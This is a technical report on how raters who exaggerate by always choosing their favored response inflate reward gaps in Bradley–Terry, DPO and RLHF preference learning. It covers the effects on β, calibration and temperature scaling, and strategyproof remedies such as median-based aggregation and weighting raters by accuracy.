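Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. If p is the winner's probability of winning one game, the likelihood of this record is p⁵, which is highest at p = 1. No finite gap between the players' strengths makes p equal to 1, but a wider gap always fits better. The likelihood is 53% at a gap of 2, 91% at 4, and 99% at 6 (own arithmetic), so the estimated gap is infinite. Glickman calls this estimate a faithful summary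 of the likelihood but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since the losing player might still win the sixth game.

The same thing can happen to groups of responses. Glickman cites Lester Ford's 1957 condition that finite estimates exist only if every group of competitors has both beaten and lost to someone outside the group. Suppose raters compare two terse answers and two chatty ones. Even if they disagree about which terse answer is better, the gap between the two kinds has no finite estimate if terse answers always beat chatty ones.

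Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite wherever the probability of a choice is 0 or 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a finite best reward exists if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

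Sincere raters can also agree by chance. If each choice has a 60% chance of favoring A, three choices all go the same way 28% of the time, and ten do so only 0.6% of the time (own arithmetic). Collecting more sincere choices on the pair therefore soon produces some disagreement. But if every rater prefers A and always chooses it, collecting more choices never produces any.

### Why β then fails to restrain DPO

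In DPO, the implied reward gap between two responses is β times the change in their log-odds from the reference model. If raters choose one response 60% of the time, training on that pair should stop when the implied gap reaches 0.41. Doubling β halves the change in log-odds needed to reach that gap, so the tuned model stays closer to the reference.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued that this restraint disappears when preferences are deterministic. If A always wins, the implied reward gap is infinite, and dividing it by any β still gives infinity. The tuned model therefore never produces B, however large β is. They add that small datasets make the problem worse, because a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous after a few choices.

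In one test, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, and the results formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on the top response at every value of β tested.

An alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the choice probability where the standard objective uses its log-odds. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two responses, A and B, the tuned model's log-odds of producing A are (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the frequency with which raters choose A. With β at 1, the model produces A 62% of the time if raters always choose A, and 52% of the time if they choose sincerely and pick A 60% of the time (own arithmetic). Universal exaggeration therefore multiplies the tuned log-odds by five here, but it can't make them infinite.

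Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may handle unanimous data better than DPO. The reward gaps that best fit such data are infinite, but an actual reward model underfits and learns finite ones, so the KL penalty in the tuning step still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when each response appears in only one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. DPO can then bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by pushing the rejected responses' probabilities toward zero, as long as the chosen responses keep some probability. The loss doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes.

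For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 10% each (my arithmetic). A tuned model that gives them 50% and 1% makes the chosen response 50 times as likely as the rejected one. A second tuned model that gives them 1% and 0.0001% makes it 10,000 times as likely, so the second model has the lower loss, even though it produces the chosen response a tenth as often as the reference model did. Nearly all of the second model's output consists of responses that no rater compared.

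Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to such a solution but can't change the solution itself. Suppose training adjusts the log-odds between two responses directly, at a constant learning rate, starting from even odds (own arithmetic). If choices are unanimous, training eventually reaches odds of 148 to 1 with β at either 1 or 2, but takes about 36 times as long with β at 2. If sincere choices favor one response 60% of the time, training stops at odds of 1.2 to 1 with β at 2 and 1.5 to 1 with β at 1.

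This failure doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. Preference datasets often hold one label per pair, and one label always agrees with itself.

As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose distillation, which trains a separate reward model first, then trains the language model so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's. These target gaps are finite because the reward model gives every response a finite score. To test the method, they relabeled summaries with a reward model and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. Distillation did better than DPO and IPO on the length-biased data, especially in versions that also penalized departures from the reference model. On unbiased data, the methods performed similarly.

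The tests examined length bias, not exaggerated preferences. A reward model fitted to exaggerated choices would have enlarged reward gaps, and distillation would reproduce them. In the example where half the raters exaggerate, the target gap would be 1.39 instead of 0.41.

### What keeps gaps finite in practice

**Limited training.** As the gap widens, each further choice of A widens it less. At a constant learning rate, reaching a gap of 5 on unanimous choices takes about 18 times as long as reaching a gap of 2, and reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5 (own arithmetic). Training usually ends well before then, so the final gap depends partly on when developers stop training, which is unrelated to what raters prefer.

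**Penalties.** Glickman describes adding a small, equal number of imaginary wins and losses to each pair. With half a win for each side, ten unanimous choices give a gap of 3.0, a hundred give 5.3, and a thousand give 7.6 (own arithmetic). The gap is always finite, but a fixed penalty has less effect as unanimous choices accumulate. Other methods penalize large scores directly. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) adds a penalty on squared scores because the comparisons it uses to rank candidates always allow a perfect ordering.

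In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) add a penalty to a reward model whose input includes examples of earlier choices. The penalty pulls the model's estimate toward a uniform prior, under which every choice probability is equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that the best estimate for an observed choice is then always below 100%. At the strongest penalty they tried, their formula gives 67% with one example and 94% with sixteen, which correspond to reward gaps of 0.69 and 2.83 (own arithmetic). These values assume the model can set its output for each pair separately.

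A neural network scores similar responses in similar ways, so disagreement on one pair can limit the reward gap on another. Suppose raters compare 100 different pairs once each, every pair has one terse and one chatty answer, and the network can distinguish the answers only by terseness. If terse answers win 60 comparisons, the reward gap settles at 0.41, even though each pair has only one label. If they win all 100, the gap has no finite limit.

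The protection is weaker in a larger network, which may learn other features that separate the 60 pairs from the 40. The network could then fit every label perfectly, and the reward gaps could grow without limit even though the raters were sincere.

Sharing parameters also has a drawback. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when a language model can't adjust each response's probability independently, the result of DPO depends on how often raters compared each pair. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model's only parameter raises the first response's probability while lowering the second's. Most comparisons are between the first and third responses, so DPO raises the first response's probability to match how often it beats the third. This lowers the probability of the second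 response, which is the best of the three.

If the data contained only those comparisons, the fit would put the first response 2 points above the second, when it should be 1 point below (own arithmetic). If half the raters also always chose their favored response, the gap would grow to 3.7 points. Exaggeration on one pair would make the model worse on a pair where nobody exaggerated. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables that let the implied rewards move in directions the model's own parameters don't allow. It outperformed DPO in their tests on language models.

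A developer can also clip the scores to a fixed range, as in the models Wills and colleagues analyze. They judge the fit partly by how often the tuned model moves toward the preferred response, compared with the reference. That measure counts only the direction of each change, so it wouldn't show whether a gap had grown from 0.41 to 1.39.

### Uniform and uneven inflation

If exaggeration multiplies every reward gap by the same number, developers can undo it by multiplying β by that number. In the earlier case, with half the raters exaggerating, raising β from 1 to 3.4 returns A's share of the output to 60%. Choosing that number is difficult because a pooled frequency of 80% could equally come from sincere raters who choose A 80% of the time.

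Deterministic choosing rarely has such a uniform effect, because it inflates weak preferences more than strong ones. Suppose raters have a 60% preference on one prompt and a 90% preference on another, and half of them always choose their favored response on both. The reward gap on the first prompt grows from 0.41 to 1.39, a factor of 3.4, while the gap on the second grows from 2.20 to 2.94, a factor of 1.3. The table shows how often the tuned model produces the favored response if the reference model is equally likely to generate either one (own arithmetic).

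| Raters' choices | β | Prompt with a 60% preference | Prompt with a 90% preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sincere | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Half deterministic | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| Half deterministic | 1.34 | 74% | 90% |
| Half deterministic | 3.42 | 60% | 70% |

No single β restores both figures. A value large enough to correct the slight preference also suppresses the strong one.

Some researchers have proposed varying β or the reward scale, though not to correct for exaggeration. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) cites earlier work finding that a high β works best for pairs with a large gap and a low β for pairs with a small one. A high β would limit the effect of a slight preference that exaggeration had made look strong, but it would limit the effect of a truly strong preference just as much.

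We can't tell a strong preference from low-noise judgment by looking at choices alone, as the earlier comparison of a noisy and a precise rater showed. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same point about prompts, where noise can also vary. A prompt on which raters choose deterministically therefore looks like one on which they judge with very little noise.

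In their method, raters also state how strongly they prefer a response, and each stated strength sets a margin that the reward gap should exceed. The method subtracts the margin from the gap and divides the result by a learned, prompt-specific scale between one half and two. A version that also corrects for response length beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a Skywork reward model. Those results come from the margin, the scale and the length correction combined. The learned scale may also reflect unclear prompts or errors in the models used to estimate it, and raters who want more influence could overstate their preferences here too.

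Uneven inflation can also change the order of responses, as in the earlier example where one rater's exaggerated preference for B over C moved B ahead of A. This can happen even when preferences are very slight. In one case of Xing's example, A wins 52.5% of its comparisons with each of the others, and B beats C 62% of the time, which puts B first. If B had beaten C only 52.5% of the time, A would have come first. If about a fifth of the raters always choose B over C, that is enough to raise B's win rate against C from 52.5% to 62% (own arithmetic). Changing β can't restore the original order, because it rescales all the gaps by the same factor.

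### From strength to headcount

Suppose 40% of raters prefer A with a probability of 95%, and the other 60% prefer B with a probability of 60%. All make the same number of choices (own arithmetic). If they choose sincerely, A's pooled frequency is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 62%

If raters always choose the response they favor, A wins 40% of comparisons, because 40% of raters prefer it. The fitted reward gap changes from 0.49 in A's favor, when raters choose probabilistically, to 0.41 in B's. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, A's share of the output falls from 99% to 2%.

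The order reverses well before everyone exaggerates. If the minority keeps choosing sincerely, A and B tie once half of the majority always choose B.

When raters are sincere, each minority rater, who strongly prefers A, contributes a net 0.9 choices to A per comparison, while each majority rater, who slightly prefers B, contributes a net 0.2 to B. A minority rater therefore counts 4.5 times as much as a majority rater, but they count equally if all raters always choose their favored response.

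One view is that this loses information. Khorasani and colleagues point out that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength, although raters can often report both. If 95% means that the minority cares much more about the answer, a model that produces B leaves many people slightly better off and a smaller number much worse off. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a related concern, preference collapse, in which a model tuned without a KL penalty always produces the highest-scoring response, regardless of minority preferences. Sincere choices protect the minority in this example by giving its response the highest score, but they don't prevent collapse. With β at 0.1, the majority instead almost never gets the response it prefers.

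The other view is that each rater should count equally. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability that A is preferred as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers A. By that definition the correct figure is 40%, and the sincere choices distort it by giving extra weight to more consistent people.

Whether the extra weight is fair depends on why the minority is so consistent. Its members may care more about the answer, in which case sincere pooling reflects a real difference in preference strength, but if they just judge more steadily, they get 4.5 times the influence for that alone.

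Pooling sincere choices doesn't weight raters in proportion to their reward gaps either. The minority's gap of 2.94 is 7.3 times the majority's 0.41, but each minority rater counts only 4.5 times as much as a majority rater. A rater can contribute at most one net choice per comparison, however large their gap, so the pooled fit increasingly underweights preferences as they get stronger.

When only some raters always choose their favored response, the result follows neither view. A gets 38% of the choices if only the majority does this and 64% if only the minority does. Two raters with the same slight preference can then have different amounts of influence, because one exaggerates and the other does not.

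## What exaggeration does to calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated reward model gives the favored response an 80% chance in each of 1,000 comparisons, raters choose that response about 800 times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning. But the difference between two responses' scores implies a probability that raters will choose one over the other, which developers can compare with new choices.

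### Reported choices or preference strength

Developers might want the model's probabilities to match either the choices raters report or the strength of the raters' preferences, meaning how often raters would choose each response if they reported sincerely. The two targets are the same if every rater is sincere.

In the previous section's example, where every rater has a 60% preference for A and half of them always choose it, the fitted model predicts that raters will choose A 80% of the time. That is accurate for this group, which will keep choosing A at that rate. But new raters with the same preference who choose sincerely will pick A only 60% of the time, so the prediction is 20 percentage points too high for them (own arithmetic).

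A developer needs the 80% to forecast the next batch of labels from the same raters, and the 60% to know how much better those raters think A is.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define calibration differently in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their target is the share of annotators who prefer a response, and they assume that each annotator's preference is fixed. In the example, every rater prefers A, if only slightly, so the target would be 100% and a prediction of 80% would be too low. They train several reward models and give each a weighted vote. As few as two to four models matched annotators' vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward function that always sides with the majority could.

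The rest of this section takes preference strength as the target because, under the other two definitions, more data from the same raters would not reveal any calibration error caused by exaggeration.

### Why a standard test finds nothing wrong

The loss on a pair is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency of the choices (see the first section). If raters choose A 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.50 for a model that predicts 80% and 0.59 for one that predicts 60% (own arithmetic). Training therefore moves the model's probabilities toward how often raters choose each response and away from how strongly they prefer it, if the model is flexible enough to fit the frequency on each kind of pair.

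Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Judging with Confidence* for language models that judge responses and state a probability. The judge's best answer is the frequency of the labels, whether it is scored by log loss or squared error (apart from a small cap on extreme probabilities under log loss).

Developers usually test a reward model on choices they held out from the same dataset. The same raters made those choices in the same way, so A wins 80% of them too.

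The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, developers sort the predictions into bins of similar probability, find the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the differences:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so the first response's observed win rate would always be 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, avoids this by also including every pair in reverse order.

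In the example, ECE is 0 on held-out choices by the original raters and 0.20 on choices by new, sincere raters (own arithmetic). It is 0 for the original raters because two errors cancel out. The prediction is 20 points too low for the deterministic raters among them and 20 points too high for the sincere ones. A developer could see this difference by splitting the results by rater. But as with the repeated-pair test, a consistent rater might have steady preferences rather than exaggerated ones.

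A developer might also wrongly conclude that the new raters are careless. The model favors A in either case, so its accuracy is 80% on the original raters' choices and 60% on the new raters', but the new raters' choices are the better guide to preference strength.

Kaufmann and colleagues criticize calibration error for mixing up whether a model orders responses correctly with whether it gets the distances between them right. They propose measuring only the distances, by correlating the sizes of the true and predicted reward gaps. That measure would miss most of the exaggeration. If half the raters always choose their favored response, preferences of 60%, 80% and 90% become predictions of 80%, 90% and 95%, but the correlation between the true and predicted gaps is still above 0.99 (own arithmetic). The measure also requires the true rewards, which real datasets generally lack.

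### What researchers have measured

The most relevant data come from datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses and said how strong their preference was. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two of them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and the paper treats a one-point difference as a slight preference.

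One Bradley–Terry model was trained on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. Both were tested on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Training labels | MultiPref, annotators agreed | MultiPref, mostly ties | HelpSteer2, annotators agreed | HelpSteer2, mostly ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
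| Majority label | 79% | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Every label | 67% | 58% | 72% | 63% |

Taking the majority label has much the same effect on the data as deterministic choosing, because it turns a three-to-one split into a unanimous choice. The models trained on majority labels were more confident in every column than those trained on every label, including on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The comparison isn't perfect, because training on every label also gives the model several times as many records. The figures also can't fall below 50%, because they always refer to the response the model scores higher, so random error alone would push them somewhat above 50% on ties.

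Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap indicated that annotators had disagreed. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every label didn't help. These models learned little about disagreement even before exaggeration is taken into account. This casts doubt on the arithmetic above, which assumes that a model can learn the frequency for each kind of pair. A different type of model, which learned a mean and a variance for each response and used the annotators' stated preference strengths, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

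Stated strength is an imperfect standard too. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the "slight" and "clear" labels in MultiPref to train reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, was only 0.6 percentage points higher than with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a difference that could easily be chance. Using agreement between the four annotators instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people report their own preference strength noisily.

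Collecting several labels per pair also gives only a rough estimate of the preference frequency. With four sincere labels and a 60% preference, the standard error on one pair is 24 points, more than the 20-point inflation in the example (own arithmetic). A developer would have to average over many pairs of the same kind to detect the inflation.

Other studies measure calibration against correct answers. In *RewardUQ*, models trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench. The researchers had first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so this result describes carefully tuned models. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, converted reward models' scores for four candidate responses into the probability that each was best, and compared those probabilities with the answers in RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended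 to be more accurate, and the relationship was weakest for math and for following precise instructions.

A developer can learn little about preference strength from a good result on a calibration test that scores correctness. If a model picks answers with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, it is well calibrated on the benchmark, even if raters only slightly preferred the correct answers.

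Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the choice of target can make calibration scores badly misleading. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it. When they counted the majority's answer as correct, an ideal model that reproduced the exact distribution of those judgments had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model they had trained on the task, scored better, at 0.14. The ideal model always favored the majority's answer, so it was always right, but its confidence averaged only about 75% because people disagreed. By this measure, a reward model that correctly predicted 60% for a slight preference would look underconfident.

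### Other causes of overconfidence

None of these measurements shows that raters exaggerated, and overconfidence has several ordinary explanations. The models in *RewardUQ* learned from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model, so human strategy can't explain their errors. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions, and *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing benefit of size to greater overconfidence in larger models.

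Overfitting is one cause of overconfidence. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a Bradley–Terry model did better on held-out MultiPref pairs after two passes through the training data than after three. Hong and colleagues describe a related failure in which continued training pushes choice probabilities toward 100%. As the previous section explained, even sincere choices can have this effect when each pair has only one label. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that developers add further overconfidence when they use the majority label.

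Testing the model on new choices from the same raters can sometimes distinguish these causes from exaggeration. An overfitted model predicts more agreement than the new choices show. A model that has accurately learned exaggerated choices is well calibrated on this test and miscalibrated only for sincere raters. If both problems are present, correcting the overfitting would lower the ECE on the original raters to zero but would not remove the exaggeration.

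### Label smoothing and temperature scaling

Label smoothing trains a model as if each recorded choice had a small chance, ε, of being wrong. With ε at 0.1, a choice of A counts as 0.9 of a choice for A and 0.1 of a choice for B. The prediction in the example becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

which is still 14 points above the raters' 60% preference. Smoothing also shrinks preferences that nobody exaggerated. If all raters are sincere, a 95% preference becomes a prediction of 86%. Setting ε to one third would bring the 80% down to 60%, but then no prediction could exceed 67%, and the sincere 95% preference would come out as 65% (own arithmetic). Halpern and colleagues distinguish smoothing from training on real vote shares, which differ from pair to pair according to how much annotators disagree.

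After training, developers can use temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap by the same number, the temperature. They choose the temperature that minimizes the loss on held-out labels. In the example, the model already predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so if the held-out labels come from the same raters, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the gaps unchanged.

Temperature scaling on sincere held-out labels reduces the miscalibration but can't remove all of it. The table, calculated for this report, assumes that three kinds of pairs are equally common and that half the raters always choose the response they favor on each.

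| Sincere preference | Model's prediction | With label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | With temperature scaling on sincere labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 88% | 91% |

The best temperature, about 1.6, reduces the average error from 10.8 points to 4.9, but it leaves the slight preference too high and makes the strong one too low. Dividing all the gaps by one number has the same drawback as raising β, as described in the previous section. Label smoothing reduces the error only to 7.7 because it lowers strong preferences the most, when the weak ones are the most exaggerated.

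An exact correction exists if a developer knows the fraction f of raters who choose deterministically and all raters favor the same response:

sincere preference = (pooled frequency − f) / (1 − f)

If f is one half, this turns 80% back into 60% and 97.5% back into 95%. But the pooled data aren't enough to determine f, and raters often favor different responses.

In experiments, the success of temperature scaling depends on the labels. In Baan and colleagues' study, it cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 when the majority's answer counted as correct, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the full distribution of human judgments fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues tested language-model judges against ten labels per pair, generated by another language model playing randomly chosen personas. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.13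 to 0.08 for one judge and from 0.21 to 0.15 for another.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) traces part of the problem to the usual fitting procedure, which assumes that each item has one certain label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead fits the temperature to the full distribution of annotators' labels, which keeps information that a majority vote would discard. But if half the annotators choose deterministically, the favored response still gets 80% of the labels.

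Sincere labels may also be hard to find, because even an honest rater with a slight but steady preference for A would choose A every time, which would move the temperature in the wrong direction.

### Which uses depend on the probabilities

Exaggeration that leaves the order of the responses unchanged does no harm when a developer only picks the highest-scoring one. It also doesn't affect accuracy on a benchmark where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

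The probabilities do matter when a system uses them to decide whether to abstain. Suppose a system passes a comparison to a human reviewer whenever the reward model is less than 75% confident. It would pass on a slight preference, predicted at 60%, but would settle the same comparison automatically if exaggeration had raised the prediction to 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an additional calibration step before developers use reward scores for safety checks or for deciding which model should handle a request, but that step would also need sincere labels.

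Judging a single response against a fixed standard is harder still. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores are relative, which makes it difficult to set a threshold for an acceptable response. Its method can also learn from responses labeled good, normal or bad.

Preference strength also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, and raters prefer success to the mediocre result 60% of the time and the mediocre result to catastrophe 99% of the time. If raters choose at these rates, the risky action's expected reward is 0.09 below the safe action's. If half of them instead always choose the outcome they favor, it is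 0.72 above (own arithmetic). A system that maximizes expected reward would then take the risk, even though the order of the three outcomes hasn't changed.

Combining rewards can go wrong in the same way. If raters choose A 60% of the time on helpfulness and B 70% of the time on safety, adding the two reward gaps puts B ahead by 0.44. If half the helpfulness raters instead always choose A while the safety raters remain sincere, A leads by 0.54 (own arithmetic).

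*RewardUQ* lists several uses for estimates of a reward model's uncertainty, such as penalizing uncertain rewards and choosing which pairs to label next. Many of these estimates come from training several reward models and measuring how much their predictions differ. If all the models are trained on the same exaggerated choices, they can all predict close to 80% for a pair where the raters' preference is slight, and collecting more choices from the same raters will bring the predictions even closer together. A developer who chooses pairs with predictions near 50% to label next would also tend to skip these slight preferences, because exaggeration has moved their predictions away from 50%.

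## Methods that remove the gain, and what they cost

A pooled Bradley–Terry fit depends on the average of everyone's choices, so a rater can move it by choosing the favored response more often than their preference warrants. Label smoothing and temperature scaling shrink the fitted preference strengths but leave that incentive in place. Other methods change how developers combine the choices, give raters a reason to choose sincerely, or measure preference strength separately. Most of these other methods require developers to record who made each choice.

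### Taking the median

Suppose five raters state their preference for A over B as 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7 (own arithmetic). The mean is 0.49 and the median, or middle report, is 0.45. If the rater at 0.6 reports 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.57 but the median doesn't change. The reward gap implied by the mean goes from −0.04 to +0.28, which reverses the order of A and B, while the gap implied by the median stays at −0.20.

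Raising a report that is already above the median doesn't change the median. The rater at 0.6 could move it only by reporting less than 0.45, which would push it further from 0.6. LeGrand and Cytron note that with an odd number of voters, nobody who wants the outcome to be close to their own rating can gain by misreporting.

A rater who wants as much of one response as possible can still gain by exaggerating. The rater at 0.45, who slightly prefers B, could lower the median to 0.4 by reporting 0. If all five raters want as much of their favorite as possible, they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the median becomes a majority vote, with a result of 0. It also becomes a majority vote if each rater makes a single forced choice, so this method needs either stated probabilities or many choices from each rater.

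LeGrand and Cytron use the same five numbers to show a drawback of the median. The two voters who reported 1 don't affect the median, whereas the mean, 0.4, reflects everyone's vote.

One proposed compromise uses the value where the average would settle if everyone kept exaggerating until nobody wanted to change their report. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating because the rule already does it for them. The result is the median of the voters' reports and a set of evenly spaced extra reports, one fewer than the number of voters. With five voters, the extra reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The votes 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 then produce 0.4, the same as their mean, and the original five reports produce 0.45 whether the fourth rater reports 0.6 or 1 (own arithmetic).

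LeGrand and Cytron also tuned a more general version on critics' ratings of 4,581 films. With the best setting, results were typically within about 0.03 of the average on a 0-to-1 scale, so in this case protecting against exaggeration changed the result only slightly.

With three or more responses, the medians for different pairs can contradict each other. Suppose one rater gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a second gives them 0, 2 and 1, and a third gives them 1, 0 and 2. The median gap then puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and C ahead of A by 1 (own arithmetic), which no single set of rewards can match. LeGrand and Cytron cite a more general obstacle, a theorem by Lin Zhou that when outcomes have more than one dimension, no method except dictatorship is strategyproof for every kind of single-peaked preference. A voter's preference is single-peaked if they have an ideal outcome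 and like others less the further they are from it. Taking a separate median in each dimension can still work if what a voter wants in one dimension doesn't depend on the others.

### A median of reward functions

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF in a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. Each rater again has their own weights on a response's features, and the method has four steps:

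1. Fit each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's choices.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that is likely to contain the weights the rater reported. The region shrinks as the rater makes more choices.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, and do this for every combination of weights in the regions. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate language model by its lowest average reward under any of those medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

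Suppose three raters' weights on terseness are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the median is 0.2. If developers can make the model terser without changing any other feature, the best model is as terse as possible. The same would be true if the median were 2, because only its sign matters. A rater who multiplies all their weights by ten gains nothing, because the signs stay the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method is exactly strategyproof if it observes the reported weights directly.

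In practice, it has to estimate the weights from choices and can get a sign wrong. This leaves a small advantage for exaggeration. Even over 100 comparisons, a sincere rater with a 60% preference for A has about a 1.7% chance of choosing it less than half the time (own arithmetic). A deterministic rater never sends the wrong signal. With high probability, the gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

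Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons each rater makes, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The factor κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover everything the language model might do. It depends on which pairs the rater sees but not on which responses the rater chooses, so the rater can't influence it. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

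The guarantee assumes that the average feature values the model can achieve form a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, so that developers can set each feature independently. Many features of text trade off against each other. Suppose every response is either terse or detailed, and three raters have these weights (own arithmetic):

| Rater | Weight on terse | Weight on detailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
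| First | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The detailed response wins. The first rater prefers the terse response, but the actual preference is only 52.5%. If this rater doubles both weights, to 0.8 and 0.6, those become the medians and the terse response wins, although the other two raters prefer the detailed one.

When the assumption does hold, the method discards real differences in strength along with exaggerated ones. Suppose 60% of raters give terseness a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −2. The median is 0.1, so the model becomes as terse as possible, even though the average weight is −0.74 (own arithmetic). Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee about total welfare relies on the median approaching the average as more raters take part. This happens when tastes are spread symmetrically, but in this example the two stay 0.84 apart however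 many raters there are.

The method may also need a lot of data. One term in the upper bound on lost welfare is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term constant. Actual losses may be much smaller than the bound.

### The worst case for any strategyproof method

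Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. They treat each response as a candidate in an election and apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard. It states that a strategyproof voting rule, even one that uses chance, must be a mixture of dictatorial rules, which always follow one voter, and "duples", which only choose between two fixed candidates.

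Neither following one rater nor choosing between two fixed responses reliably finds a compromise. Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each (own arithmetic, following their construction). The second choice has a total value of 9.9, while following any one rater gives a total of 1. A rule limited to two fixed responses will usually leave out the compromise if there are many responses.

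Wojtowicz and colleagues' main example of a strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen rater. It has this weakness, but their estimates, described earlier, showed only limited losses on four real datasets. The bound of k therefore describes a strategyproof method's worst case rather than its usual performance. The median of reward functions avoids this bound only because the rectangle assumption excludes examples like this one.

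### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024) keep the average but make a rater's future influence depend on how accurate their reports turn out to be. In each round, raters state a probability that one response is better than another, and the system trains the language model on the weighted average. Once the correct answer is known, the system updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

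The error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and α sets how quickly weights change. If a rater's belief is q and their report is r, they expect a squared error of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. For a 60% belief, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting certainty gives 0.40. With α at 0.1 and one judgment per round, a rater who always holds well-calibrated 60% beliefs and reports them honestly would keep an expected 30% of their starting weight after 50 rounds, compared with 13% if they reported certainty each time (own arithmetic).

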